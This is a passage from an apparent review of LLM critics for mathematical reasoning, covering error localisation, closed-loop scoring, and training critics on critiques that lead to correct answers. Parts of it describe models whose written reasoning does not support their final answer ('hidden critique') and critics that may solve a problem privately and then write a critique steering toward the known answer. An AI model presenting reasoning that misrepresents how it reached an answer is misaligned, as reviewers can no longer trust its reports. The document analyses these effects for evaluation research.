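Larger models identify premises well, with GPT-4o finding 94% of them on GSM8K. In flawed GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-70B recognised 61% of native errors and 12% of accumulation errors when given the full preceding text. When given only the premises it had listed, it recognised 75% of native errors and 58% of accumulation errors, but it accepted 89% of correct steps instead of 97%. This drop was much larger for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which went from accepting 91% of steps in sound MATH solutions to accepting 51%.

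However, PARC finds accumulation errors by following links forward from errors it has already found. If the critic accepts step 0 of the marble trace, it has no basis for flagging the steps built on it as accumulation errors. Following the links backward would be more useful. Once step 2 looks odd, the critic would need to recheck only the steps it depends on, which could rule out much of a long solution with several branches.

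Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. When GPT-4o saw the full text of flawed GSM8K solutions, it classified 75% of steps correctly if a model had planted the error and 54% if the error was natural. All the errors in MedReason are planted, so PRO may do worse on mistakes that solvers make on their own than its results there suggest.

### Reading ahead to the end

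Zhang and colleagues, whose GPRM critics also appeared in the tests above, give their critic all the steps after the one it is judging, not just the next one. It also receives the problem and the earlier steps, with its own verdicts on them. For each step, it then writes four short analyses: whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it serves the original question, and whether it is valid in itself.

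In the marble trace, this critic could use the fractional answer when judging step 0. It could also recognise a detour, where a solver tries an idea that looks wrong on its own but later proves useful. A critic that stopped at that idea would report a false first error. One version of GPRM named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to detours.

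Removing the later steps lowered the average ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter GPRM from 72.3 to 56.3. This large drop may partly reflect how much this critic had learned to rely on them. GenPRM-7B, a somewhat larger critic that doesn't read ahead, scored 74.3, the same as the best 4-billion-parameter GPRM. A critic therefore doesn't need to see later steps to score well on ProcessBench, whose traces mostly lack the long detours that would make reading ahead valuable.

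Reading ahead may also introduce a bias. Human labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so Zhang and colleagues had a model write the missing later steps for part of their training data. They kept only continuations that ended in a wrong answer. A critic trained on these examples could learn to treat a correct final answer as evidence that every step was sound, but ProcessBench contains hundreds of traces that reach a correct answer despite an error in an earlier step.

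The number of extra tokens depends on when the critic works. A finished solution already contains the later steps, and reading them used about 10% more tokens. When the critic guides a solver during the search for an answer, each candidate solution must first be completed, which raised total token use by 72%.

### Running the trace as a program

Making a step executable is another way to avoid accepting it because it sounds right. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a model translate a written solution into a small programming language. Each step lists its premises and is either an assumption, a calculation, a deduction or a conclusion. The computer checks the order of the premises and runs the calculations, and a language model judges the deductions one at a time.

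A separate model call first extracts the facts and constraints from the problem without access to the solution. If it had the solution, it might leave out a constraint because the solver had violated it. For the marble problem, it could record that S = 1.2A and that both numbers must be whole.

The program would run step 2 and find the division correct, but the resulting state would violate the whole-number constraint. After step 3, the other constraint would fail too, because 1.2 × 29.33 is 35.2 but S is 36.67. These violations reliably show that something is wrong, but they point to steps after the one where the error was made. To locate the mistake in step 0, the critic still has to judge whether "20% more" in one direction means "20% fewer" in the other. Declaring the premise at least gives the critic that specific claim to check.

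Zhong and colleagues send each error report back to the solver, which gets up to five attempts in total. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking solved 27 of 30 competition problems from AIME 2025 with this help and 25 without it. Its success rate at planning a robot's route through a grid, where a computer can easily check the constraints, rose from 60% to 89%. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, VeryTrace wrongly accepted 9.7% of flawed traces and wrongly rejected 11.4% of sound ones. That test scored only whether VeryTrace accepted or rejected each trace, so it doesn't show how often the reported step was the one where the error was made.

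### Errors that do not reach the answer

So far, finding where the error began has mattered because the answer depends on it. But a long reasoning trace may also contain errors that the model later abandons. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by planting arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the models' reasoning and letting them continue. These models write private reasoning before a separate final answer, so the researchers could score each separately.

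Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, rarely corrected the mistake within their reasoning on GSM8K, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer after the reasoning had ended with a wrong result. On the harder MATH problems, this happened in 41% to 59% of cases. In one example, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then correctly answered $18. A larger share of Qwen3-4B's corrections appeared in its reasoning. It corrected the mistake there in 43% of the GSM8K cases and 82% of the MATH cases. In another 20% and 11%, respectively, only the final answer was right.

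Phan and colleagues call the silent recovery "hidden critique". They found similar behaviour when they used new problems that the models could not have memorised, and when they hid the original question so that the model had to rely on its reasoning. They also calculated the average difference in internal activations between recovered runs and ordinary ones. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activations as it worked raised its accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The models may still be doing something simpler than detecting an error, such as adding 3 and 4 again when they rewrite the solution for the final answer.

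Silent recovery is much rarer without planted mistakes. It occurred in fewer than 2% of ordinary runs, but most of those runs contained no error. Among GSM8K runs whose reasoning ended with a wrong result, the final answer was right in about 5% to 11%, depending on the model. These figures don't include natural errors that a model corrected before its reasoning ended. A planted slip like 3 + 4 = 6 is unlike anything these models would normally write, whereas they tend to accept their own mistakes again when they recheck them.

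Agents also correct some of their own errors. *ExComm* (2026) measures this with a critic that lists each factual error, the step where it occurred and the step, if any, where the agent corrected it. The critic is given a reference solution because it could not otherwise determine what a web search should have found. In tests where several agents worked independently on mathematics and research tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite agents corrected 18.5% of their errors and Qwen3.5-4B agents corrected 47.8%.

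ExComm's own method is another way to expose an error early. It compares the beliefs of parallel agents after each step, investigates contradictions, and sends the result to the agents concerned. For about 70% of the errors the critics examined, at least one other agent had already stated something different. With this method, the recovery rates rose to 38.7% and 61.8%. The critic's instructions inflate the increase somewhat, because they require the critic to report at least one uncorrected error whenever the final answer is wrong. Any method that produces more right answers will therefore tend to show a higher recovery rate.

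### What to count as the first error

Suppose the marble solver had reached 36.67, noticed that a fraction of a marble is impossible, gone back to S = 1.2A, and answered 30. Step 0 is still wrong, so the usual label is 0. But restarting from step 0 would discard a successful repair, and −1 would be more useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether to trust the answer.

The most useful record would show both where an error entered and where the solver repaired it, as ExComm's does. If a benchmark needs a single index, the best choice for a trace with backtracking is probably the earliest wrong step that the final argument still relies on. Errors that the solver openly withdrew would not count, nor would ideas it was only trying out, unless it later treated those ideas as established. This index gives a critic a clear place to start a correction, unlike DeltaBench's list of every faulty section.

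Silent recoveries should still count as errors. If the written reasoning ends at $20 but the answer is $18, the reasoning doesn't support the answer, and a reader can't tell whether the model corrected a mistake or made a lucky guess. An agent's wrong actions should also count as errors, even if it notices them later, unless it can undo their effects.

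## Does a correction that works show that the critique was right?

A critic that names the right step may still misunderstand the error. Having it correct the solution seems like a good check, because a critic that has misunderstood the error should usually struggle to reach the right answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an exception, which it presents as an example of successful self-correction.

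In one math problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each guest she invites, because a quarter of them won't come. She invites 16 friends and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags and spends $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracts the four friends who won't come and then multiplies the other 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice and gives $18. When the researchers ask it to find problems with its answer, it replies that it was wrong to use 0.75 bags per invited guest, although that figure comes from the problem and is correct. It then multiplies 16 by 3/4 and reaches $24, so the correction works even though the critique misidentified the error.

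### Why a right verdict is weak evidence

Earlier benchmarks mostly judged critics by their verdicts. *CriticBench* has about 3,800 answers by eight models to questions on mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and algorithms, and it scores a critic by whether it correctly calls each answer right or wrong. The paper gives reasonably good reasons for this choice. Detailed marking schemes suit only particular tasks, reliable human markers are expensive, and using GPT-4 as the marker would introduce its errors and make it impossible to evaluate GPT-4 itself. An earlier benchmark of the same name, from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), also compares verdicts with known labels.

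There are only two possible verdicts, so a critic can often be right by luck, or by comparing final answers without examining the steps. For the human check mentioned earlier, which preceded their RealCritic benchmark, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique solutions to 100 MATH problems from CriticBench, and graduate students in technical subjects judged the critiques:

| Analysis | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
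|---|---|---|
| Rated high-quality | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Rated low-quality | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Scoring by verdict wrongly gives credit for the 26.0% of cases in which the critic either rejected a wrong solution without finding its real error or accepted a correct solution while claiming that one of its steps was wrong.

The 14.6% are critiques that reached a wrong verdict but still counted as high-quality, because in those cases the students judged only whether the analysis contradicted the verdict. A critic could approve every step of a wrong solution, call the solution correct, and meet that standard. Only the 55.3% were good critiques in the ordinary sense.

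The percentages fit a sample of 123 critiques, with 32 in the 26.0% group. Sampling error alone therefore gives a range of about 18% to 34%. The students were also shown an argument that the critique was poor and asked whether that argument was true, which may have encouraged them to agree. But even at 18%, more than a fifth of the right verdicts would have come with a poor analysis.

Researchers can instead grade the text of a critique. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, had GPT-4-turbo do this and compared its ratings with those of human experts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement in ranking, it scored 66 with a good reference critique and 47 without one. People averaged 79. So grading the text works moderately well, but mainly when a good critique of the same answer is already available.

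### Scoring the correction instead

Scoring a critique by its verdict or its text is open-loop evaluation, while closed-loop evaluation scores the correction made from it. The terms come from control theory, where a closed-loop system feeds its output back into its input. For N problems, the score is

closed-loop score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ans(tᵢ) = aᵢ],

where tᵢ is the correction for problem i, ans(tᵢ) is its final answer and aᵢ is the known answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The critic's comments on the steps and its conclusion don't appear in the formula. They matter only if they affect the correction.

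RealCritic applies this to 2,093 solutions from eight sets of questions. Five sets cover mathematics, from GSM8K to OlympiadBench, and three are multiple-choice sets, mostly on science: ARC-Challenge, MMLU-STEM and the graduate-level GPQA-Diamond. Almost exactly half the solutions have the right final answer. Tang and colleagues took the wrong solutions from strong models where they could, because these models' detailed reasoning gives a critic more to examine. They took the right ones from weak models, whose steps are more often doubtful.

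They test critics in three ways:

- **Cross-critique:** the critic checks and corrects the collected solutions.
- **Self-critique:** the critic solves each problem itself, then checks and corrects its own solution.
- **Iterative critique:** after either of these, a further prompt asks the critic whether it is sure and tells it to analyse the solution again.

The average results, in percent of right final answers, were:

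| Critic | Solving directly | After self-critique | Change | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 |

All six models date from 2024. Only o1-mini gained from self-critique, and Tang and colleagues suggest that its architecture or training may suit it to self-reflection.

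The average gain depends heavily on two test sets, however. When solving directly, o1-mini scored 20.1% on College Math, where the other five models scored 40% to 46%, and 68.1% on ARC, where they scored 87% to 94%. After self-critique, it roughly caught up with them on both sets. A model this capable probably gave many correct answers the first time, but in a form that the automatic marking missed. Without these two sets, its average change is −2.9 points. That figure is also misleading, because it comes from very large drops on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, where the other models' scores also fell.

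OlympiadBench provides better evidence that o1-mini's self-critique helped. The model already had the highest direct score of the six there, at 49.4%, and self-critique raised it to 55.8%. None of the others gained more than 1.5 points. With further rounds of critique, three of the six models got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept most of its advantage.

### What the score means when half the solutions are right

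A critic can make a right solution wrong as well as repair a wrong one. Let s be the share of right solutions that it spoils and r the share of wrong solutions that it repairs. When half the solutions are right,

score = ½(1 − s) + ½r.

A critic that returns every solution unchanged has s = 0 and r = 0, so it scores 50%. Tang and colleagues use this score as the baseline for cross-critique. A critic scores 50% + (r − s)/2, so it beats the baseline only if r is greater than s.

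Suppose there are 100 right solutions and 100 wrong ones. A cautious critic spoils 10 of the right ones and repairs 30 of the wrong ones, leaving 90 + 30 = 120 right answers out of 200, or 60%. A bolder critic spoils 40 and repairs 60, which gives the same score (60 + 60 = 120) but loses two-fifths of the solutions that were already right.

The formula also puts bounds on r and s in the published tests. Qwen2.5-72B scored 26.8% in cross-critique on GPQA, 23.2 points below the baseline. So s must exceed r by 46.4 points, which means the model spoiled at least 46.4% of the right solutions. On ARC it scored 84.8%, so it must have repaired at least 69.6% of the wrong solutions.

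For a solver that is right with probability p, the score becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r. Correction then helps only if

r/s > p/(1 − p).

If a solver is right 95% of the time, always accepting a critic's corrections raises its accuracy only if the critic repairs wrong solutions at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A critic that repairs 60% of the wrong solutions must spoil fewer than about 3% of the right ones. Many critics that do well on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would make a strong solver worse if it always accepted their corrections.

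### How a poor critique can score well

The 50% baseline is too easy to beat for a critic that can solve the problems itself. Such a critic could ignore the given solution, solve the problem from scratch and present the result as a correction. Its score would then be its ordinary accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B got 64.0% of the questions right when solving them directly and 57.2% in cross-critique. It beat the baseline by seven points, but it would have done better without reading the solutions. The same is true of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B-Math and, by a small margin, LLaMA-3.1-70B.

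These scores suggest that Qwen2.5-72B wasn't simply solving every problem afresh, since its cross-critique and direct scores would then be about equal. Its cross-critique score was lower on five sets, including GSM8K and ARC, where it rarely needed help, probably because wrong solutions misled it on questions that it could otherwise answer. It was higher on College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, where the model could solve fewer than half of the problems directly but half of the solutions it received were already right. The scores don't show how the model reached any particular right answer. It may have repaired the solution it was given, solved the problem afresh or approved a solution that was already right.

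A critic can also get full credit for approving a solution with faulty reasoning, because RealCritic classes a solution as right if its final answer is right. Tang and colleagues print an example in which a very small model has to find how many digits follow the decimal point in 1/2¹⁰. The model proposes multiplying "the base by the number of digits in the base", which makes no sense, and then gives the right answer, 10. Such cases may be common in RealCritic, as they are in ProcessBench, because RealCritic's designers preferred weak models' solutions when choosing ones that reached the right answer.

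A correction can work even when the critique's verdict was wrong. *CriticBench* reports cases in which a model solves a problem and corrects someone else's answer to it, but misjudges whether that answer was right.

Another published example from RealCritic shows the effect of extra attempts. The problem is to find how many factors one must erase from an equation so that it has no real solutions. The given solution's answer is 1,008. The critic rejects step 2 and answers 2. When a follow-up prompt is used to check whether it is sure, it rejects step 2 again and answers 2,016, which is right. The critic blamed the same step both times, so the location of the error it identified can't explain why only the second correction worked. The published correction gives the number without an argument. The problem comes from the 2016 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the critic may have remembered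 the answer.

Tang and colleagues knew that critics might take shortcuts, so they prompted the critic to keep the solver's steps up to the first error and continue from there. They also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct check whether the critic solved the problem before critiquing it, or pointed out an error but worked around it instead of fixing it. Human reviewers read 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the rules, so they left the automated check out of the scoring.

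That is good evidence that critics followed the format, but it can't rule out the main shortcut, in which a reasoning model such as o1-mini solves the problem in its hidden reasoning and then writes a critique that leads to the answer it already has. Solving first isn't necessarily bad. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* found that writing a corrected solution first helped models locate errors. The critique still has to be true, though, and the order in which the critic writes its parts doesn't show whether it is.

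### How a good critique can score badly

A critic may explain an error perfectly and then make a new mistake in the correction. The closed-loop score would count this as a failure, although a person could have used the explanation.

Whether a correction succeeds can depend heavily on the model that makes it. In CriticEval, Lan and colleagues gave the same human-checked critiques to different models and measured how many of their revised answers to mathematics and coding problems were right. GPT-4-turbo was right in 69.7% of cases, GPT-3.5-turbo in 64.0% and Llama-2-7B in 21.0%. The critiques were identical, so the differences come from the models, and someone who judged the critiques by Llama-2-7B's corrections would have thought them poor.

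They also kept the repairing model fixed and changed the source of the critiques:

| Model making the repair | Critiques by Llama-2-70B | Critiques by InternLM2-20B | Human-checked critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 5.3% | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.2% | 10.3% | 50.5% |

Better critiques led to better corrections. On average across the models in the study, 43.7% of corrections were right when the model had a human-checked critique, compared with 13.0% with its own critique and 14.4% with none. Their own critiques did not help these models, which are now old, on such problems.

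The human-checked critiques had an unfair advantage, though. GPT-4-turbo drafted them with access to the right answers, and people then revised the drafts. Some of the critiques may give away the answer or the method, and a model that copies the answer from a critique passes the test without using the analysis.

A cleaner experiment would use one fixed model to make the repairs. It should be different from the critic and too weak to solve most of the problems alone. The researchers would then vary what it sees:

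| What the repairing model sees | What its success rate measures |
|---|---|
| The problem | How often it can solve the problem afresh |
| The problem and the flawed solution | Whether the attempt helps or misleads it |
| The same, with the index of a random step | Whether a prompt to try again anywhere is enough |
| The same, with the index of the true first error | How much the location adds |
| The same, with the critic's explanation as well | How much the explanation adds |
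| The same location, with a plausible but false explanation | Whether the explanation needs to be true |

The explanations must not contain the final answer. The experiment should also include correct solutions, to measure how many the repairing model makes wrong, and researchers should repeat it with several repairing models. If a false explanation worked as well as the critic's, a successful correction would show only that the critic had located the error.

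### Requiring the right step and the right answer

The stricter scoring of ProcessBench described earlier combines the two tests. Tang and colleagues used it to evaluate SCRIT, a critic trained on its own critiques. On a flawed trace, the critic succeeds only if

|j − j*| ≤ 1 and ans(t) = a,

where j is the step it names, j* is the step that the annotators marked, t is its correction and a is the right answer. The final score is again the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound traces.

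They added the second condition after finding critiques that named the right step for the wrong reason. In a handshake problem, the critic correctly picks step 2 but gets the graph theory wrong, and its correction gives 22 handshakes instead of 12. In a geometry problem, it picks the right step, but its comments contradict each other and it misses the misuse of Pythagoras' theorem. In a problem about the sum of a finite geometric series, it finds the faulty step but misidentifies the error and arrives at 2047/2048, which is also wrong. All three would count as successes under plain localisation F1.

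The next table sets these joint scores beside the plain localisation scores that Zheng and colleagues measured on the same four problem sets.

| Critic and score | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, location only | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, location and correction | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| o1-mini, location only | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
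| o1-mini, location and correction | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |

On GSM8K, both critics lose only a few points when they must correct the solution as well as locate the error. On Omni-MATH, they lose more than half their score, even though the joint test accepts a location that is one step off.

The two tests also differ in other ways. Both tests prompt the model for a step-by-step critique and the index of the first error, but only the joint test also prompts it for a correction. Automatic marking may also miss some right answers to Olympiad problems, because those answers can be complicated expressions. The location-only figures for Qwen2.5-72B come from single answers, and the model scored up to six points higher with a majority vote over eight answers. The published averages aren't comparable, because the joint average includes a fifth set, PRM800K.

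However, differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a fall of 44 points. If o1-mini still accepted 91.7% of the sound Omni-MATH traces, a joint score of 38.6 would mean that it both located and corrected the error in about 24% of the flawed ones. In the location-only test, it found the first error in 74.8% of flawed traces. The same calculation for GSM8K gives about 80%, compared with 88.9% in the location-only test.

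Showing that a step in an Olympiad solution is false can take one line, while finishing the problem can take a new idea. So o1-mini's failure to correct two-thirds of the Omni-MATH errors it found doesn't show that it misunderstood them. The joint score doesn't distinguish a critic that identifies exactly what is wrong but can't finish the proof from one that guessed the step. This makes it a demanding test of a structured critique, but too strict for judging whether a critic could warn a supervisor about a bad solution.

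It can also be too lenient. The critique of the problem about cubes and consecutive integers, described earlier, rejected step 3 for a false reason when the error was in step 4, yet its correction reached the right answer. That critique would meet both conditions.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Two studies from 2023 tested these abilities separately. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the fifth. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the right location in only 52.9% of traces with its best prompt.

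To test fixing alone, Tyen and colleagues used the true location. They kept every step before the mistake and had PaLM 2 write the next step again with some randomness, trying up to eight times to get a different one. It then completed the solution as usual. They compared this with restarting from a random step:

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
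|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |

Knowing the true location raised the repair rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5. But on every task, most wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the paper's title is generous. The spoiling rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 traces with right answers. They cover only right answers that PaLM 2 had reached despite a mistake, because the researchers left traces without mistakes unchanged.

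PaLM 2 received no explanation of the mistake and no indication that there had been one. It repaired up to 43.9% of the wrong answers by trying again from the right step. A critic that named the right step but gave a nonsensical reason might therefore do about as well, provided the reason didn't mislead the model making the correction.

Tyen and colleagues also calculated how the benefit of correction depends on the solver's accuracy. With the rates for tracking swapped objects, correction would raise a solver's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%. They then simulated imperfect critics and found that, on most tasks, correction gained more than it lost once the critic located 60% to 70% of the mistakes correctly. Neither GPT-4 nor a small classifier they trained to locate mistakes was that accurate.

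Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They had models review and revise their own answers, with and without an answer key. With the key, a model revised an answer only if it was wrong, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

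Using the answer key in this way sets s to zero in the earlier formula, so accuracy can't fall. It also means that guessing can raise accuracy. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key. Two guesses among the four remaining options, without repeats, would correct half of the wrong answers and bring accuracy to 87.9%. The model could therefore have made nearly all of this gain without understanding its errors.

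They identified two further sources of false gains, which can also affect closed-loop tests:

- **More attempts.** Three copies of a model that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total. A simple majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.
- **Better instructions.** In an earlier study, self-correction had improved short texts that were supposed to include a list of concepts. The first prompt hadn't clearly asked for all of them. In Huang and colleagues' repetition, self-correction raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement in the first prompt gave 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

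### What reasoning models changed

The models in these 2023 studies usually wrote one short solution and stopped. Reasoning models check and revise their work before they give a first answer, so they already do much of what Huang and colleagues tested as a second round. This leaves less for an additional round of self-critique to fix. The extra round is worthwhile only if it improves answers more than letting the model reason for longer or taking a vote among several answers, and the RealCritic results for o1-mini don't include that comparison.

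Reasoning models are also much better at finding errors. In 2023, GPT-4 found about half of the mistakes in word sorting and similar tasks. A year later, o1-mini found three-quarters of first errors in Olympiad-level mathematics. Tyen and colleagues had explained that self-correction fails because models can fix errors but can't find them, so their explanation no longer fits well. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini could find many more errors than it could correct, so the difficulty seems to have reversed.

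## How can corrections that work be used to train a critic?

A program can easily check whether a correction reaches the right answer, which makes corrections a practical way to collect training data for a critic. Researchers have a model write critiques of many solutions, keep those that lead to a successful correction or approve a solution that was already right, and train a critic on them. Nobody has to write critiques by hand. But the method needs problems with known answers, and an unsound critique can still lead to a right answer, so the critic also learns from any bad critiques that pass the filter.

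### The five cases in Critic-CoT

Zheng, Lou and colleagues decide what to do with each critique as follows:

| Solver's answer | Critique | Corrected answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Finds no error | None | Discard: the critic missed something |
| Wrong | Names an error | Wrong | Discard: the correction failed, or the critic missed an earlier error |
| Wrong | Names an error | Right | Keep the critique and the correction |
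| Right | Finds no error | None | Keep the critique |
| Right | Names an error | Not used | Discard: the critique could be wrong |

After discarding a critique, they sample again, up to 16 times. Retrying gives bad critiques more chances to pass. If a mistaken critique led to the right answer 5% of the time, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of 16 mistaken critiques did so.

The last two rows have a different weakness. When a solver reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the rule keeps a critique that approves the step and discards one that correctly objects to it. Such solutions are common on Olympiad-level problems, so the rule would often teach a critic to approve faulty reasoning there.

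Zheng, Lou and colleagues checked samples of the data they kept. At least 96% of the corrections were flawless, but the critiques of wrong solutions identified both the first error and the reason for it in only 86% of cases on GSM8K and 85% on MATH. So about one in seven of these critiques was wrong about the error or the reason for it but was still kept. Approvals of solutions were justified in every GSM8K case sampled and in 92% of MATH cases.

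*Critique-RL* (2025) reports a somewhat better result from a later check. Of 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, 93.3% were of high quality. In 3.8% of the 600, the critic had wrongly approved the original solution, but the solver fixed it anyway.

### Training in two stages

In the first stage, GPT-4-Turbo writes critiques, and Zheng, Lou and colleagues train Llama-3-70B-Instruct on those that pass. In the second stage, the trained model critiques up to five right and five wrong solutions of its own per problem. If it fails 16 times, GPT-4-Turbo writes the critique instead. The researchers then train the original Llama model again on the data from both stages.

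The second stage also made the training data more balanced. The first-stage MATH data had 69,775 critiques of wrong solutions and only 1,606 of right ones. A critic trained on this data alone flagged 94% of wrong solutions, but more than a third of the solutions it flagged were right. Letting it correct its own work lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. The second stage added 51,618 critiques of right solutions and 65,456 of wrong ones.

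They used the final model in two ways. In repeated correction, it critiques and corrects one solution until it finds no more errors or reaches a limit. In filtering, it critiques many independent solutions, discards those it judges incorrect, and takes a majority vote among the rest. MATH500 is a set of 500 test problems from MATH.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one solution | 89.6 | 50.4 |
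| Trained model, one solution | 91.7 | 57.6 |
| Trained model, repeated correction | 93.3 | 57.8 |
| Vote among 96 solutions | 94.8 | 64.6 |
| Vote among 96 solutions, after filtering | 95.4 | 66.6 |
| Vote among 512 solutions | – | 65.4 |
| Vote among 512 solutions, after filtering | – | 68.4 |

Repeated correction raised the number of MATH500 problems solved by just one. Accuracy fell to 53.4% after the first round, because only 29% of the correct solutions that the critic flagged stayed correct, while 18% of the flagged wrong ones became correct. The gains in later rounds mostly made up for this loss.

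Filtering does better, probably because a false alarm does less harm. If the critic wrongly discards one correct solution, other correct ones usually remain in the vote. Filtering 96 solutions gave a slightly better result than an unfiltered vote among 512, and used about 61,000 tokens per problem instead of roughly 150,000. The three-point gain at 512 solutions is a difference of 15 problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

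Training on critiques and corrections also made the model better at solving problems on the first attempt. When it was trained on GPT-4-Turbo's solutions instead, it scored only 48.0% on MATH500. But the solution data had one example per problem, while the critique data had 188,455 examples for about 12,000 problems, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

### Hints for the model that writes the critiques

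Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, try to get better critiques before filtering. In their method, AutoMathCritique, GPT-4o writes the critiques with hints that depend on how the solver, mainly Llama3-8B, produced the flawed solution:

| How the solver produced the flawed solution | Hints given to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
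| It solved the problem repeatedly until it made a mistake | A correct solution |
| It rewrote a correct solution from some step onwards, with more randomness | A correct solution and the step where the error probably starts |
| It inserted a specified type of mistake into a correct solution and continued from there | The exact step and a description of the mistake |

Xi and colleagues collect critiques from GPT-4o in two ways. The model either reads the whole solution and names the first error, or judges one step at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The second method is easier for GPT-4o. When a solution has the right answer, GPT-4o gets no hints, and the researchers keep its critique only if it approves every step.

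Their filter is stricter than Critic-CoT's. The solver makes ten corrections from each critique of a flawed solution, and the critique stays only if more than 30% of them are right. Suppose a critique is useless, but the solver still has a 10% chance of getting each correction right. At least one of the ten would then succeed 65% of the time, but four or more would succeed only about 1% of the time.

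The filter works less well on easier problems. If the solver would succeed half the time without help, a useless critique would pass 83% of the time. Comparing the solver's success rate with and without the critique would largely solve this. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check that the critique is relevant and useful, because checking only for a right answer may let through critiques that did nothing to produce it.

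Crowd workers judged only 1.2% of a sample of the AutoMathCritique data to be low quality. The detailed hints may explain much of the difference from Critic-CoT, though the workers may also have applied a looser standard.

Xi and colleagues trained critics on the resulting 76,321 examples and had a fine-tuned Llama3-8B solver revise its work using the critics' feedback. With an 8-billion-parameter critic, the solver's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 24.3% on MATH. With a 70-billion-parameter critic, its accuracy reached 76.9% on GSM8K and 33.9% on MATH. The larger critic can solve many problems that the solver can't, so some of this gain may come from critiques that explain how to solve a problem.

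The smaller critic's feedback repaired 16.2% of the wrong MATH answers, which alone would have raised accuracy to about 30.6%. Accuracy reached only 24.3%, which implies that the feedback also led the solver to replace more than a third of its right answers with wrong ones.

This damage is avoidable when the answers are known. Xi and colleagues also used the critic while training the solver, and gave the critic only solutions with wrong answers. They added the successful corrections to the solver's own right solutions, retrained it, and repeated the process three times. The solver reached 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH, compared with 64.6% and 20.2% when it trained only on right solutions it had found without a critic. Some of this gain came from using more computing on hard problems. Using the critic again at test time added at most 0.3 points for single answers, so the solver seems to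 have already gained most of the benefit during training.

### Why critics approve wrong steps

A filter can only select from the critiques a model writes, and many of these approve a step without properly checking it. *DeepCritic* (2025) suggests one reason: when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critiqued a step, it often followed the solver's logic and repeated much the same calculation. In the marble problem, a critic that checks 66 ÷ 1.8 by redoing the division will confirm the result without questioning the equation. DeepCritic therefore adds a second pass, in which the model checks the step in a different way or criticises its first critique.

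Training on example critiques doesn't necessarily stop a model from accepting wrong answers and steps. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that critiques its own steps as it reasons. After supervised training, it judged 4% of its answers wrong when 27% were, and 11% of its steps wrong when about 20% were.

A critic can still approve steps without checking them even when it has a correct solution to compare with. Tang and colleagues found critiques that approved every intermediate step, then rejected the last one because the answer didn't match the correct one.

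### SCRIT

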